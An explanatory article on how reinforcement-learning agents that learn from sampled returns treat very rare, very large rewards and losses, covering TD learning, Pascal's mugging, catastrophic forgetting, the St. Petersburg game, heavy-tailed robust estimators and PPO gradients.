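# How reinforcement learning from sampled returns handles rare, enormous rewards

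## Learning from sampled returns, and the puzzle of tiny probabilities

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) traces the method's spread from control problems and games to robots and language models.

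Very rare events are a problem for an agent that learns from sampled returns, because a reward or loss that occurs once in a million attempts may never occur in training. If it doesn't, its size has no effect on what the agent learns. In decision theory, the study of rational choice, a large enough payoff can instead outweigh any small probability. Whether remote possibilities of enormous gain or loss govern a trained agent's behaviour or have no effect on it depends on the details of how the agent learned.

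### States, actions and returns

A drive home from work, an example from *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), illustrates the basic terms. Here the driver is a program. At each moment it observes a state, made up of the car's location, the time and whether it is raining. It picks an action, such as staying on the highway or turning off. The environment, meaning everything outside the program, then produces a new state and a reward, in this case minus one for every minute that has passed. This loop repeats until the car reaches home and the run ends.

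The return is the total reward over one run, so a 43-minute trip has a return of -43. Many tasks also discount rewards, multiplying each one by a factor g between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86 when g is 0.99. The drive home needs no discounting, so g is 1.

The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network. Two trips under the same policy can go differently because the policy may be partly random and because traffic varies. The return of one trip is a sampled return. The expected return is the average return over all possible trips, weighted by their probabilities, and standard reinforcement learning aims to maximise it. The agent never observes the expected return. It has only sampled returns and value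 estimates, which are its learned guesses at the expected return from a given state or action.

### Two ways of learning from a trip

In an example from Sutton and Barto, a driver leaves the office at six on a Friday and expects to be home in 30 minutes. After 20 minutes the driver exits the highway in good time and expects the rest of the trip to take 15 minutes, so the value estimate is -15. The car then gets stuck behind a slow truck and is still there at 30 minutes, with an estimated 10 minutes to go. The whole trip takes 43 minutes.

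One way to learn from this is to wait for the full return. The drive from the highway exit took 23 minutes, eight more than estimated. With a step size of one half, the agent corrects half the error and moves its estimate for the exit from -15 to -19. Sutton and Barto say this change is probably too large, since the truck was probably just bad luck. Any sampled return has this problem because it mixes what is typical of a situation with chance events.

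Temporal-difference (TD) learning, for which Sutton gave the first formal results in 1988, does not wait. After each step the agent applies this rule:

V(s) := V(s) + a[r + gV(s') - V(s)]

V(s) is the value estimate for the state the agent has just left, V(s') is the estimate for the next state, r is the reward received between them, and a is the step size. The bracket compares the old estimate with one based on slightly more information. For the stretch behind the truck, the difference is -10 + (-10) - (-15), or -5. With the same step size, the estimate for the highway exit falls to -17.5 while the car is still on the road. In this simplest version, a surprise at the end of a trip changes only the estimate for the state just before it. Earlier states' estimates change on later trips, when the agent passes through those states again.

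An agent that keeps such estimates for actions as well as states can act on them by taking the action with the highest one, with an occasional random choice to find out about the others. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead. After a run the agent compares the return G with a baseline b, usually its own value estimate, and changes the policy's parameters θ:

θ := θ + a(G - b)∇log π(action | state)

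The last factor is the direction of parameter change that makes the chosen action more likely. The parameters move in that direction if the return was above the baseline and in the opposite direction if it was below.

Suppose the car can go home by the highway, which takes 45 minutes, or by a shortcut, which takes 35. It has been choosing each half the time, so its trips have averaged 40 minutes. This evening it takes the shortcut, so G - b is +5. If the policy consists of one number, the log-odds of choosing the shortcut, and the step size is 0.01, the probability of the shortcut rises from 0.500 to 0.506. After many such updates, the car usually takes the shortcut. Murphy notes that the gradient estimate can have a very high variance, which slows learning, and that many methods therefore combine policy gradients with TD, which they use to learn the baseline.

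Now suppose the shortcut crosses an unguarded railway line. One trip in 100,000 ends in a collision, which the designer scores at minus two million. That takes 20 off the shortcut's expected return, bringing it to about -55, against -45 for the highway, so the highway is better. Yet every shortcut trip without a collision produces the same update in favour of the shortcut as before, because the penalty enters the calculation only when a collision happens.

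A jackpot, a very rare and very large reward, causes the opposite error. Suppose the railway line is gone and the highway has a prize of two million, again on one trip in 100,000. The highway's expected return is about -25, the best available, but ordinary trips still push the agent away from it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), who trained small language models in a puzzle world, state the principle in their title, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*.

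### Expected utility and Pascal's mugging

Weighing outcomes by their probabilities is much older than reinforcement learning. Decision theorists call it expected-utility maximisation, where utility is a number that expresses how good an outcome is. The usual justification is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate for reinforcement learning. It lists four conditions on a person's preferences between gambles:

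- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles, even if only to be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: the preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: given a best, a middling and a worst outcome, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middling one.

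Anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, about how preferences carry over time. If that also holds, a discounted sum of rewards can serve as the utility function. So Murphy can describe searching for the policy with the highest expected reward as an instance of the maximum expected utility principle.

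The four conditions set no upper limit on utility, and this causes a problem. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. This notation expresses very large numbers in a few symbols. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is incomparably larger.

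Yudkowsky considers an AI that sets its initial probabilities by Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that assigns lower probabilities to hypotheses that require longer programs to describe. A short program can describe 3^^^^3, so raising the stakes to that number makes the stranger's story only slightly less probable. The threat is absurdly improbable, but its probability multiplied by the stakes is still enormous.

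*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the problem into a dialogue and replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and offers to repay ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance of that at perhaps one in 1,000. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, or 20,000 livres, but Pascal reasonably thinks the man is far less likely to be willing or able to pay that much.

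The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks Pascal how likely it is that he both has them and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for his wallet, which is worth one such day. The expected gain is 100 days minus the one day the wallet is worth, so Pascal hands it over.

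The order of events matters. Pascal's early reply works because he lets the probability fall as the promise grows, and he loses once he has committed himself to one probability for every promise. Suppose each bigger promise multiplies the payoff by 100 and divides the probability by 10. Each then adds ten times as much to the expected utility as the one before, and the least likely promise on the list decides the matter. If the probability fell by a factor of 1,000 each time, the contributions would shrink and ordinary outcomes would decide. So the dispute is largely about which of the two falls or rises faster, and under Solomonoff induction the payoff wins. (The St. Petersburg game, a coin-tossing gamble with an infinite expected payoff, raises a related difficulty without a mugger.)

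Another reply is that the possibilities cancel, since paying could be just as likely as refusing to get the people killed. Yudkowsky answers that they would have to cancel exactly, because any remaining difference, multiplied by 3^^^^3, would outweigh every other consideration. Some difference is likely, because people who announce what they will do carry it out more often than chance would predict.

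De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considered an agent that gives positive probability to every computable hypothesis consistent with its evidence. If the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of every action is undefined because the sum does not converge. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, reached the same conclusion for whole policies, but admitted that one of the assumptions was perhaps not so plausible. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, concludes more generally that maximising expected utility is plausible in many ordinary cases but less so for tiny chances of extreme outcomes.

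Reinforcement learning often has a bound on utility, which removes the infinite version of the problem. If no reward exceeds 1 and g is 0.99, no return can exceed 100, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of any outcome adds at most a ten-billionth of a point to the expected return. Finiteness alone doesn't help at the railway crossing, because two million is already finite, one in 100,000 is an actual frequency, and their product is large enough to change which road is best.

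### The objective, the training and the finished agent

Yudkowsky worried about a machine that explicitly multiplies a stated payoff by its stated probability and acts on the result. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives a stock example, an AI whose only aim is to make paperclips. A stranger threatens to eradicate paperclips across an infinite universe unless the AI pays, and a probability of 10^-12 that the threat is genuine is enough to make it pay. A policy trained by reinforcement learning need not do any such calculation. The rewards it received in training shaped it, and a reward that someone has only promised is not among them.

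Discussions of whether trained agents would fall for a mugger often run together three questions with different answers.

One is about the training objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes the usual way of training AI agents as a search for the policy that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards. This expectation weights every outcome by its probability, however rare the outcome is. Under this objective alone, the car should take the highway, and an agent with unbounded rewards should take the mugger seriously.

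Another is about what an agent learns from a finite number of runs. Here the weight of an outcome depends on whether it occurred, how often, and what the algorithm did with the reward. Suppose two copies of the car's program train with the same traffic and the same random choices, but one scores the collision at minus two million and the other at zero. Their training and policies will be identical until the first collision.

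How a trained agent responds when someone describes an offer to it is a separate question. The car's program takes in positions, times and weather, so it cannot register a mugger's proposal. A language model can, and its answers to described gambles also reflect the text it learned from before reinforcement learning began.

The distinction between an explicit maximiser and a trained policy is not sharp. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists a model of the environment as an optional part of a reinforcement-learning system. An agent that plans with such a model can assign a value to being hit by a train, even if this has never happened to it, provided its model includes trains. Even without a model, training might produce a policy that does some optimising of its own. A contributor to the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* makes this point about policy-gradient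 methods, arguing that an agent can learn a learning algorithm. Both possibilities are reasons to examine particular agents before concluding that they are immune to the mugger.

All three questions arise for a catastrophe, a very rare and very large loss, as well as for a jackpot. Yudkowsky's stranger makes a threat and Bostrom's makes a promise, but the arithmetic is the same. A rare danger is not necessarily a Pascalian offer, though, which is a proposal whose appeal comes entirely from a tiny probability of gaining a vast payoff or averting a disaster. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* criticizes the use of the term for anything with high stakes, whatever the odds. An agent loses nothing by ignoring an empty promise, but if a thousand cars take the shortcut home every day, a train will hit one of them about every hundred days.

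## What a finite sample says about an outcome that almost never occurs

A car that takes the shortcut home meets a train on one trip in 100,000. If the trips are independent, each has a probability of 1 - p of passing safely, with p = 0.00001, and the probability of n safe trips in a row is

(1 - p)^n

For small p this is very close to e^(-np), so it depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of collisions in n trips. After 10,000 trips, 90% of cars have never had a collision. After 100,000 trips, when the expected number is one, 37% still haven't. The figure falls to 5% after about 300,000 trips, or 3/p.

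One collision is also too few to estimate the danger well. Suppose an outcome worth R occurs k times in n draws. The natural estimate of its contribution to the expected return is Rk/n, while the true contribution is Rp. The count k has mean np and variance np(1 - p), so the estimate has a standard deviation of R·sqrt(p(1 - p)/n). Dividing this by Rp gives the relative error:

sqrt((1 - p)/(np))

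An accuracy of 10% therefore takes about 100/p draws, or ten million trips over the crossing, with about 100 collisions. This number does not depend on R, so a loss of two million takes as many draws to estimate to within 10% as a loss of two, even though a 10% error is a million times larger in absolute terms.

Policy gradients have the same problem. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) distinguishes ordinary driving, which contributes little to the gradient for safety training, from the rare crashes and near misses that contribute most of it. The sampled gradient is correct on average, but its variance is large enough to misdirect learning.

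### A jackpot against a sure reward

Suppose one option pays a jackpot of 10^9 with probability 10^-6 and otherwise nothing, so that its expected value is 1,000. The other option always pays 100. An agent that maximises expected return should take the gamble. Now let a large number of learners each draw from the gamble 100,000 times and value it at the average reward they received:

| Jackpots seen | Share of learners | Value estimate |
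|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.48% | 0 |
| 1 | 9.05% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.45% | 20,000 |
| 3 or more | 0.02% | 30,000 or more |

The average of these estimates over all learners is 1,000, the gamble's true expected value, but no single learner's estimate is close to it. Nine in ten would take the sure 100, and the rest overvalue the gamble at least tenfold. If the outcome were a catastrophe of the same size, nine in ten would expect no loss and the rest would overestimate the expected loss at least tenfold.

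Choosing correctly takes less data than estimating accurately. A learner that has seen one jackpot prefers the gamble until its average falls to 100, which takes ten million draws. After 4.6 million draws, 99% of learners have seen at least one jackpot and make the right choice, whereas an estimate accurate to 10% would take 100 million. (This assumes that they keep drawing from the gamble whatever their estimates. A learner that acted on an estimate of 0 would soon stop.)

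If the jackpot becomes a thousand times larger and a thousand times rarer, the expected value is still 1,000. But after 100,000 draws, 99.99% of learners have never seen the jackpot, and a learner that has seen it once values the gamble at ten million. Each time Bostrom's mugger promises more, he shifts the gamble in this direction, so a learner that goes by experience becomes less likely to react but reacts more extremely if it does.

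### Forgetting

The learners above give equal weight to every reward they have ever received. Many agents use a fixed step size instead, so that they can keep adapting when their surroundings or their own policy changes. For a gamble that ends after one draw there is no next state, and the TD rule reduces to

V := V + a(r - V)

If a learner has a step size of 0.01 and an estimate of 0, one jackpot lifts the estimate to 10^7. Each miss then multiplies it by 0.99, so it falls below 100 after about 1,150 misses. The learner prefers the gamble only while the estimate is above 100, which is about 0.1% of the time because jackpots come a million draws apart on average. The estimate averages 1,000 in the long run, but it is close to 0 at almost any given moment, and further training doesn't change this.

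A smaller step size would reduce the error but slow learning. When a and p are both small, the long-run relative error of the estimate is about sqrt(a/(2p)). Reducing it to 10% requires a step size of 0.02p, or 2 × 10^-8 for this jackpot. With that step size, the learner would need tens of millions of draws to correct a bad initial estimate of anything else.

In a table of value estimates, an entry changes only when the agent returns to that state and has a different experience there. A neural network uses the same parameters for every state, so training on ordinary states can change its estimate for a dangerous one even if the agent never returns to it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem in deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action and train on a stored buffer of past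 experience. Once an agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, it stops collecting new examples, and the old ones eventually drop out of the buffer. The penalty then no longer affects the updates, however large it was. Keeping every experience only delays the problem, because catastrophes become a vanishing share of the data. Even on toy problems, the paper's agents kept returning to catastrophic states for as long as they continued to learn.

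Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, measured the effect in the video game Pong. They defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen and set a penalty for it larger than anything the agent could earn in a game. An automated overseer blocked each attempt, but the agent still received the penalty. After mastering the game, the agent continued to attempt the catastrophe about 0.012 times per game.

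The agent's policy was partly random, so these attempts might have been accidents. Saunders and colleagues therefore made the agent always take its most probable action, and the rate rose to 0.079. When they instead switched off learning and kept the randomness, the rate fell to 0.003. With neither learning nor randomness, the agent made no attempts. During normal training, the probability the network assigned to a catastrophic action varied between 10^-9 and 0.3. These results are good evidence of forgetting, but the catastrophe in Pong was rare only because the agent had learned to avoid it, whereas a train at an unguarded crossing is rare whatever the agent does.

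The problem can persist even after very long training. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) reports that an agent still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of steps, and suggests forgetting as the cause.

### The St. Petersburg game

With enough draws and equal weights, a learner would eventually find the value of the jackpot gamble, but the St. Petersburg game has no finite expected value. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and receives 2^k dollars if this takes k tosses. The probability of that prize is 2^-k, so each possible k adds one dollar to the expected payoff. Since there are infinitely many possible values of k, the expected payoff is infinite. Yet Chen and Wang (2024) observe in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that few people would pay more than 20 dollars to play.

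William Feller found out what happens to someone who plays repeatedly. If S_n is the total gain from n games, then, as Kern and Wedrich (2013), in *The dimension of the St. Petersburg game*, state the result,

S_n / (n log2 n) → 1 in probability

That is, the chance that this ratio differs from 1 by more than any fixed margin approaches zero as n grows. The average gain per game is therefore typically near log2 n dollars, or about 20 dollars after a million games and 30 after a billion.

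The average grows only logarithmically with the number of games because the largest prizes are usually missing from the sample. In n games, a prize of 2^k dollars turns up about n/2^k times, so each prize size up to about n dollars adds about one dollar to the average. There are about log2 n such sizes, and each larger size is more likely than not to be absent. Doubling the number of games adds one more size to those likely to appear, which raises the average by about one dollar.

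The average gain over n games can still differ widely from log2 n. Kern and Wedrich cite a theorem by Anders Martin-Löf that, as n runs through the powers of 2, the difference between the two converges to a fixed probability distribution. The difference therefore becomes small only relative to log2 n. In 2^20 games (about a million), there is a 12% chance of at least one prize of 2^24 dollars or more, and a single such prize adds at least 16 dollars to the average.

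A simulation described by EconPort, an economics education site, had average payoffs of €4.5 after 250 games, €5.8 after 1,000 and €13.7 after 2,500. The prizes seem to have started at €1, which would halve Feller's figures to about €4, €5 and €5.6. The first two averages are close to these halved figures, and the third is probably so much higher because of one or a few very large prizes.

A learner that valued the game at the average gain it had observed would usually choose a sure 100 dollars over playing, because the typical average doesn't reach 100 dollars until about 10^30 games. The learner couldn't tell from its data that anything was wrong because, as Chen and Wang point out, the average of any finite sample is finite.

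### Piecing a rare outcome together

So far each run has counted as a single draw with one return. TD learning uses the individual steps within a run, which greatly reduces the data needed for some rare outcomes.

Suppose the jackpot of 10^9 lies behind three doors in a row. Each door opens on one try in 100, and a failed try ends the run, so the chance of getting through all three is again one in a million. Suppose runs can start at any door, and the agent tries each door 10,000 times. It sees each one open about 100 times, so its estimate of each probability has a relative error of about 10%. Multiplying the three estimates gives the chance of reaching the jackpot from the first door, with a relative error of about 17%. This takes 30,000 tries, and the agent has almost certainly never gone through all three doors in one run. Averaging the returns of whole runs from the first door would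 take about 34 million runs to reach the same accuracy.

If every run had to start at the first door, TD would have no advantage. Of 10,000 runs, about 100 would reach the second door, about one would reach the third, and probably none would reach the jackpot. TD's advantage comes from runs that start elsewhere and reach the later doors.

*On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) illustrates this with a shop that is testing 100 versions of a web page, all leading to the same checkout page. If each version gets 10,000 visitors, 1% of them click through to the checkout, and 1% of those buy, then each version produces about one sale. An estimate based only on a version's own sales has a relative error of about 100%, and more than a third of the versions show no sales. TD instead multiplies each version's click rate by the sale rate at the checkout,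 which it learns from the visitors to all 100 versions. Each factor has a relative error of about 10%, so their product has an error of about 14%.

Cheikhi and Russo prove that, for large datasets, the mean squared error of TD divided by that of whole-return averaging equals a number between 0 and 1, which they call the inverse trajectory pooling coefficient. It measures what share of the visits to later states came through the state being evaluated, giving the most weight to the later states that cause most of the uncertainty. For the web pages with the rates above, it is about 0.02. If there were only one version of the page, it would be 1, and the two methods would give identical estimates.

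Pooling biases TD if some versions attract people who are more likely to buy once they reach the checkout, because the pooled sale rate is then wrong for each version. The shop could avoid this by treating "checkout, reached from version 17" as a separate state, but then it could no longer pool data across versions.

*The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) applies this kind of analysis to least-squares TD for rare events. The method counts how often each state follows each other state in the data, then solves for values that make each state's value equal its reward plus the average value of the states that follow it. The aim is a small relative error even when the true value is tiny.

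Their measure is the squared relative error multiplied by the number of runs, in the limit of many runs. For whole-return averaging of an event with probability p, this is about 1/p. For least-squares TD with one-step runs and a reward only at the end, they prove that it is at most the sum, over all pairs of different states k and l, of

S(k,l) / (μ(k) Q(k,l)²)

S(k,l) is the probability of moving from k to l in one step, and μ(k) is the share of runs that start in k. Q(k,l) is the probability of getting from k to l by any route before returning to k or ending somewhere else. For the three doors, the sum is about 909, compared with an exact figure of 891. For a single door that opens once in a million tries, the only route is direct, so Q equals S and the sum is about a million, the same as for whole-return averaging.

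The bound is most useful when an unlikely long jump has likelier detours through nearby states, because Q is then much larger than S. Cheng and Weare show that, with n states, it grows no faster than n³ under three conditions:

- Every state gets at least a share α/n of the starts.
- Steps with a probability of at least c connect every state to every other, and c doesn't shrink as n grows.
- The probability of jumping straight to a state d such steps away is at most C·e^(-βd²).

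The bound is then (C/α)·e^((log c)²/β)·n³, while the corresponding figure for whole-return averaging can grow exponentially.

The experiments to test this used n = 20, 40 and 80 states in a row, with a process that moved only between neighbours and tended to linger at the two ends and in the middle. The quantities to estimate were the average time to reach either end, which grows exponentially with n, and the chance of reaching the far end first, which can be exponentially small. With 10n³ one-step runs, or about five million for 80 states, the error of least-squares TD, by the measure used, grew more slowly than n³, while the error of whole-return averaging grew exponentially.

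Those experiments chose every starting state with equal probability. Cheng and Weare also drew starting states in proportion to how often the process naturally visits them. The error of TD then grew exponentially too, and with 80 states TD usually failed to produce an estimate. They expect somewhat different numbers if the short runs came from one long run. Still, an agent that learns from its own experience is closer to the second set of experiments, since it seldom visits the states from which the rare outcome is likely.

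The result also doesn't extend to the ordinary TD rule. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts that rule, which never estimates transition probabilities, with methods that estimate them and use them to solve for the values. Least-squares TD with a table is in effect one of these methods. Cheng and Weare say that step-by-step TD converges very slowly when the rare event takes a long time to occur.

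Whether a real danger resembles three doors or one depends partly on what the agent observes. If the car could detect approaching trains, it could learn about collisions from evenings when a train was near or the car got held up on the line, but not both, by combining how often each happens. But its program receives only position, time and weather, so a collision is a single jump from an ordinary state.

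Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, modelled dangers that can strike with a small probability whatever action the agent takes, such as a failed link in a computer network or a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. They note that ordinary TD needs a very large number of samples to weight these events properly, so they used a simulator in which they could make the events happen more often.

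## Heavy-tailed returns and the estimators built for them

The rare outcomes so far have mostly had a single size, such as a penalty of two million for a collision or a reward of 10^9 for a jackpot. Stock prices, network delays and many other quantities vary widely, and very large values are only somewhat rarer than large ones. The average of a sample of such quantities can be far from the true mean. Statisticians have therefore developed estimators that limit the influence of extreme observations, so an agent that uses them learns less from jackpots and catastrophes.

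### Why plain averages fail

The variance of a reward is its average squared distance from the mean. For the jackpot gamble it is about 10^12, huge but finite. A reward that is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability x^-1.5 has a mean of 3 but infinite variance, because the squares of the large rewards grow faster than their probabilities fall.

With a finite variance, the typical error of an average over n draws shrinks in proportion to 1/sqrt(n), so cutting it tenfold takes 100 times as many draws. For the reward above, the error shrinks only as n^(-1/3), so the same cut takes 1,000 times as many. Some samples also have much larger errors than the typical one. In a sample of 10,000 draws, the largest is usually several hundred, which adds about 0.05 to the average. But about one such sample in 500 contains a reward above 30,000, enough on its own to double the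 average.

Research on heavy-tailed rewards usually assumes that

E[|X|^(1+e)] ≤ u

Here X is the reward, E is the average over all possible outcomes, u is a fixed number, and e is a number between 0 and 1. If e is 1, the condition limits the average squared reward (the second moment), so the variance is finite. Smaller values of e allow heavier tails. The reward above meets the condition for any e below 0.5.

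Heavy tails cause particular trouble for algorithms that explore by optimism, which keep a confidence interval around each estimate and favour the actions with the highest upper bounds. Let δ be the probability that an interval misses the true mean. With a finite variance, the number of draws needed for an interval of a given width grows as 1/δ for a plain average, but only as log(1/δ) for the best robust estimators. If δ is one in a million, these factors are 1,000,000 and about 14. Zhuang and Sui (2021), in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, point out that UCRL2, a standard optimistic algorithm, has to reduce δ as training goes on. Valid intervals around plain averages then widen faster than new data can narrow them, and the agent ends up choosing at random.

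### The truncated mean and the median of means

The truncated mean replaces every reward beyond a threshold with zero and averages the results. In Zhuang and Sui's version, the threshold for the t-th reward is

(ut / log(1/δ))^(1/(1+e))

It rises with t, since one extreme value does less damage to an average over many draws.

The median of means takes three steps:

1. Divide the rewards into k blocks of equal size, where k is about 8 log(1/δ).
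2. Average the rewards in each block.
3. Take the median of the block averages.

An extreme reward can distort the average of its own block, but the median hardly moves unless about half the blocks contain one.

The jackpot gamble, which pays 10^9 with probability 10^-6, shows the drawback of this. Suppose a learner knows that the second moment is 10^12 and sets δ to 1%. The truncation threshold reaches 10^9 only at draw 4.6 million, and any jackpot before then permanently counts as zero. By then, 99% of learners have seen a jackpot. For any gamble with a single rare prize, if u is the true moment, the truncated mean starts counting the prize at about the draw by which a learner has seen one with probability 1 − δ.

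The median of means is slower still. With δ at 1% there are 37 blocks, and the estimate stays at zero until 19 of them contain a jackpot, which typically takes about 26 million draws. After ten million draws, the plain average of the gamble's returns almost always exceeds the sure 100, but the median of means is almost always still zero. This is within its guarantee, which allows an error of several thousand when the variance is this large and the draws this few. Both estimators treat a catastrophe of the same size and probability as they treat the jackpot.

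The median of means has to go back over all past rewards, so Zhuang and Sui use truncation for Q-learning, a form of TD learning that updates its estimates one reward at a time. Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, use a gentler method, the Huber loss, which penalises small errors by their square and large ones only in proportion to their size. An extreme reward still affects the estimate, but beyond a certain point a larger one has no greater effect.

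### How much heavy tails slow learning

The standard measure of learning speed is regret, which is the expected reward the best policy would collect over T steps minus the expected reward of the agent's choices. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step goes to zero.

Zhuang and Sui prove that their algorithms' regret grows as T^(1/(1+e)) in long runs, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. When the variance is finite (e = 1), regret grows as sqrt(T), the same as for bounded rewards. It grows as T^(2/3) when e is 0.5 and as about T^0.91 when e is 0.1. Ignoring constants, the average regret per step after a million steps is about 0.001, 0.01 and 0.28 respectively.

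As e approaches 0, the exponent approaches 1, and the guarantee no longer implies any improvement. A different bound depends on the gap between the best and second-best policies. It includes a factor equal to the number of state-action pairs divided by that gap, all raised to the power 1/e. Lowering e from 1 to 0.1 raises this factor to the tenth power.

The example that makes learning so slow uses rare, large rewards. In a version with two options, a million rounds and a finite variance, each option gives a reward of either about 354 or nothing. The probability of a reward is eight in a million for the better option and four in a million for the other. An agent that tries each option 500,000 times will receive, on average, four rewards from the better one and two from the other, which is too few to tell them apart reliably.

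Zhuang and Sui's proofs cover problems small enough to list every state and action in a table. Huang and colleagues extended the theory to large problems in which expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. Regret over K runs again grows as K^(1/(1+e)), with a matching lower bound. Finite variance is again enough to give the same order of regret as bounded rewards.

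Later work has improved other parts of these bounds. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025) studies bandits, problems in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options with no changing state. It reduces the bound's dependence on the number of features but leaves the exponent of T unchanged. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that keeps the same exponent even if an adversary chooses the loss distributions. If the distributions stay fixed, its regret grows only logarithmically. The algorithm skips extreme losses and requires e and the moment bound as inputs.

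In Zhuang and Sui's experiments, the robust algorithms outperformed ordinary ones, which settled too early on inferior policies. On MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, truncating rewards with a rising threshold also worked better than clipping them at a fixed level. But the noise was symmetric, so extreme rewards did not indicate which action was better, and discarding them did no harm. The experiments did not test the case where a rare reward is the reason to choose an action.

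### What a moment bound rules out

A known moment bound is a strong assumption about rare outcomes. Suppose the second moment is at most u, and an outcome of size R has probability p. That outcome alone contributes R²p to the second moment, so R²p ≤ u and R can be at most sqrt(u/p). Its contribution to the mean is Rp, and therefore

Rp ≤ sqrt(up)

When e is 1, u is 100 and p is 10^-8, the outcome can add at most 0.001 to the mean. Rarer outcomes can add even less, so the bound rules out a Pascalian payoff before the agent has seen any data. The general limit is u^(1/(1+e)) · p^(e/(1+e)). With e at 0.1 and the same u and p, it is about 12, and as e approaches 0, an outcome's rarity stops limiting its contribution.

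The promises of Bostrom's mugger violate any such bound. If each promise pays 100 times as much as the last, its probability must fall by a factor of more than 10,000 each time for the second moment to be finite. A factor of 1,000 is enough to make the contributions to the mean shrink, but not to keep the second moment finite.

A bound on the average squared return that rules out the mugger can also rule out the train collision. Ordinary trips home take about 40 minutes, so a designer might think u = 10,000 is a generous bound. Under that bound, an event that happens once in 100,000 trips could add at most about 0.3 minutes to the expected cost of the shortcut, but the collision adds 20. With this value of u and δ at 1%, the truncated mean would count collisions as zero for the first 1.8 billion trips.

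Without further assumptions, an agent that has to learn the bound from data cannot match the regret of one that is given it. Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues (2023) prove this in *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* for any algorithm that lacks either u or ε. In *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, Genalti and Metelli (2026) show that when u is unknown and the variance is finite, the best worst-case regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of sqrt(T). The extra regret comes from trying options that look poor, because such an option "may still hide a rare but extremely large reward".

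Their algorithm tries all the options in turn for a while, estimates each option's mean reward by the median of means, and then commits to the one with the highest estimate. With two options and a million rounds, it spends about 13,000 rounds exploring. A one-in-a-million jackpot would almost certainly not occur in that time, and if one did, the median would remove it. The regret guarantee still holds, but only because it scales with sqrt(u), which is a million for the jackpot gamble. This makes the bound larger than the regret the agent could incur by always choosing the sure 100.

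The same algorithm works without knowing e, and its regret grows more slowly than T for any fixed e above 0. However, Genalti and Metelli prove that no algorithm can guarantee this for all values of e at once.

Genalti and colleagues' algorithm nearly matches those that know u and e, but it assumes truncated non-positivity. This means that if every reward within any given cutoff is counted as zero, the best option's average reward is zero or less. The assumption allows catastrophes but excludes jackpots. The jackpot gamble could not be the best option, because only its upper tail makes it better than a sure 100. *Quantile of Means* (2026) also excludes jackpots, because its regret bound covers losses with an unknown finite variance but requires that no loss be negative.

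### Heavy tails inside PPO

Heavy tails can also arise during training when the rewards are not heavy-tailed. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a common policy-gradient algorithm that collects a batch of experience and makes several updates from it. It weights each action's gradient by an advantage and a likelihood ratio. The advantage is an estimate of how much better the action was than the agent expected, like G - b in the update rule for the drive home. The likelihood ratio is the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the agent took it.

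Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, studied PPO on eight simulated robot-control tasks. They measured how heavy the tails were by kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far larger than the rest. At the first update from each batch, the likelihood ratios are all 1, so they can't cause heavy tails. The gradients grew more heavy-tailed over training because of the advantages, mainly the negative ones. When they divided the gradients by the advantages, the heavy tails disappeared.

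Later updates from the same batch added another source of heavy tails. The policy had changed since the agent collected the data, so the likelihood ratios spread out. If a policy draws actions from a bell curve, even a modest change can make the ratio's variance infinite. According to a formula that Garg and colleagues quote, this happens if the new curve is 50% wider than the old one.

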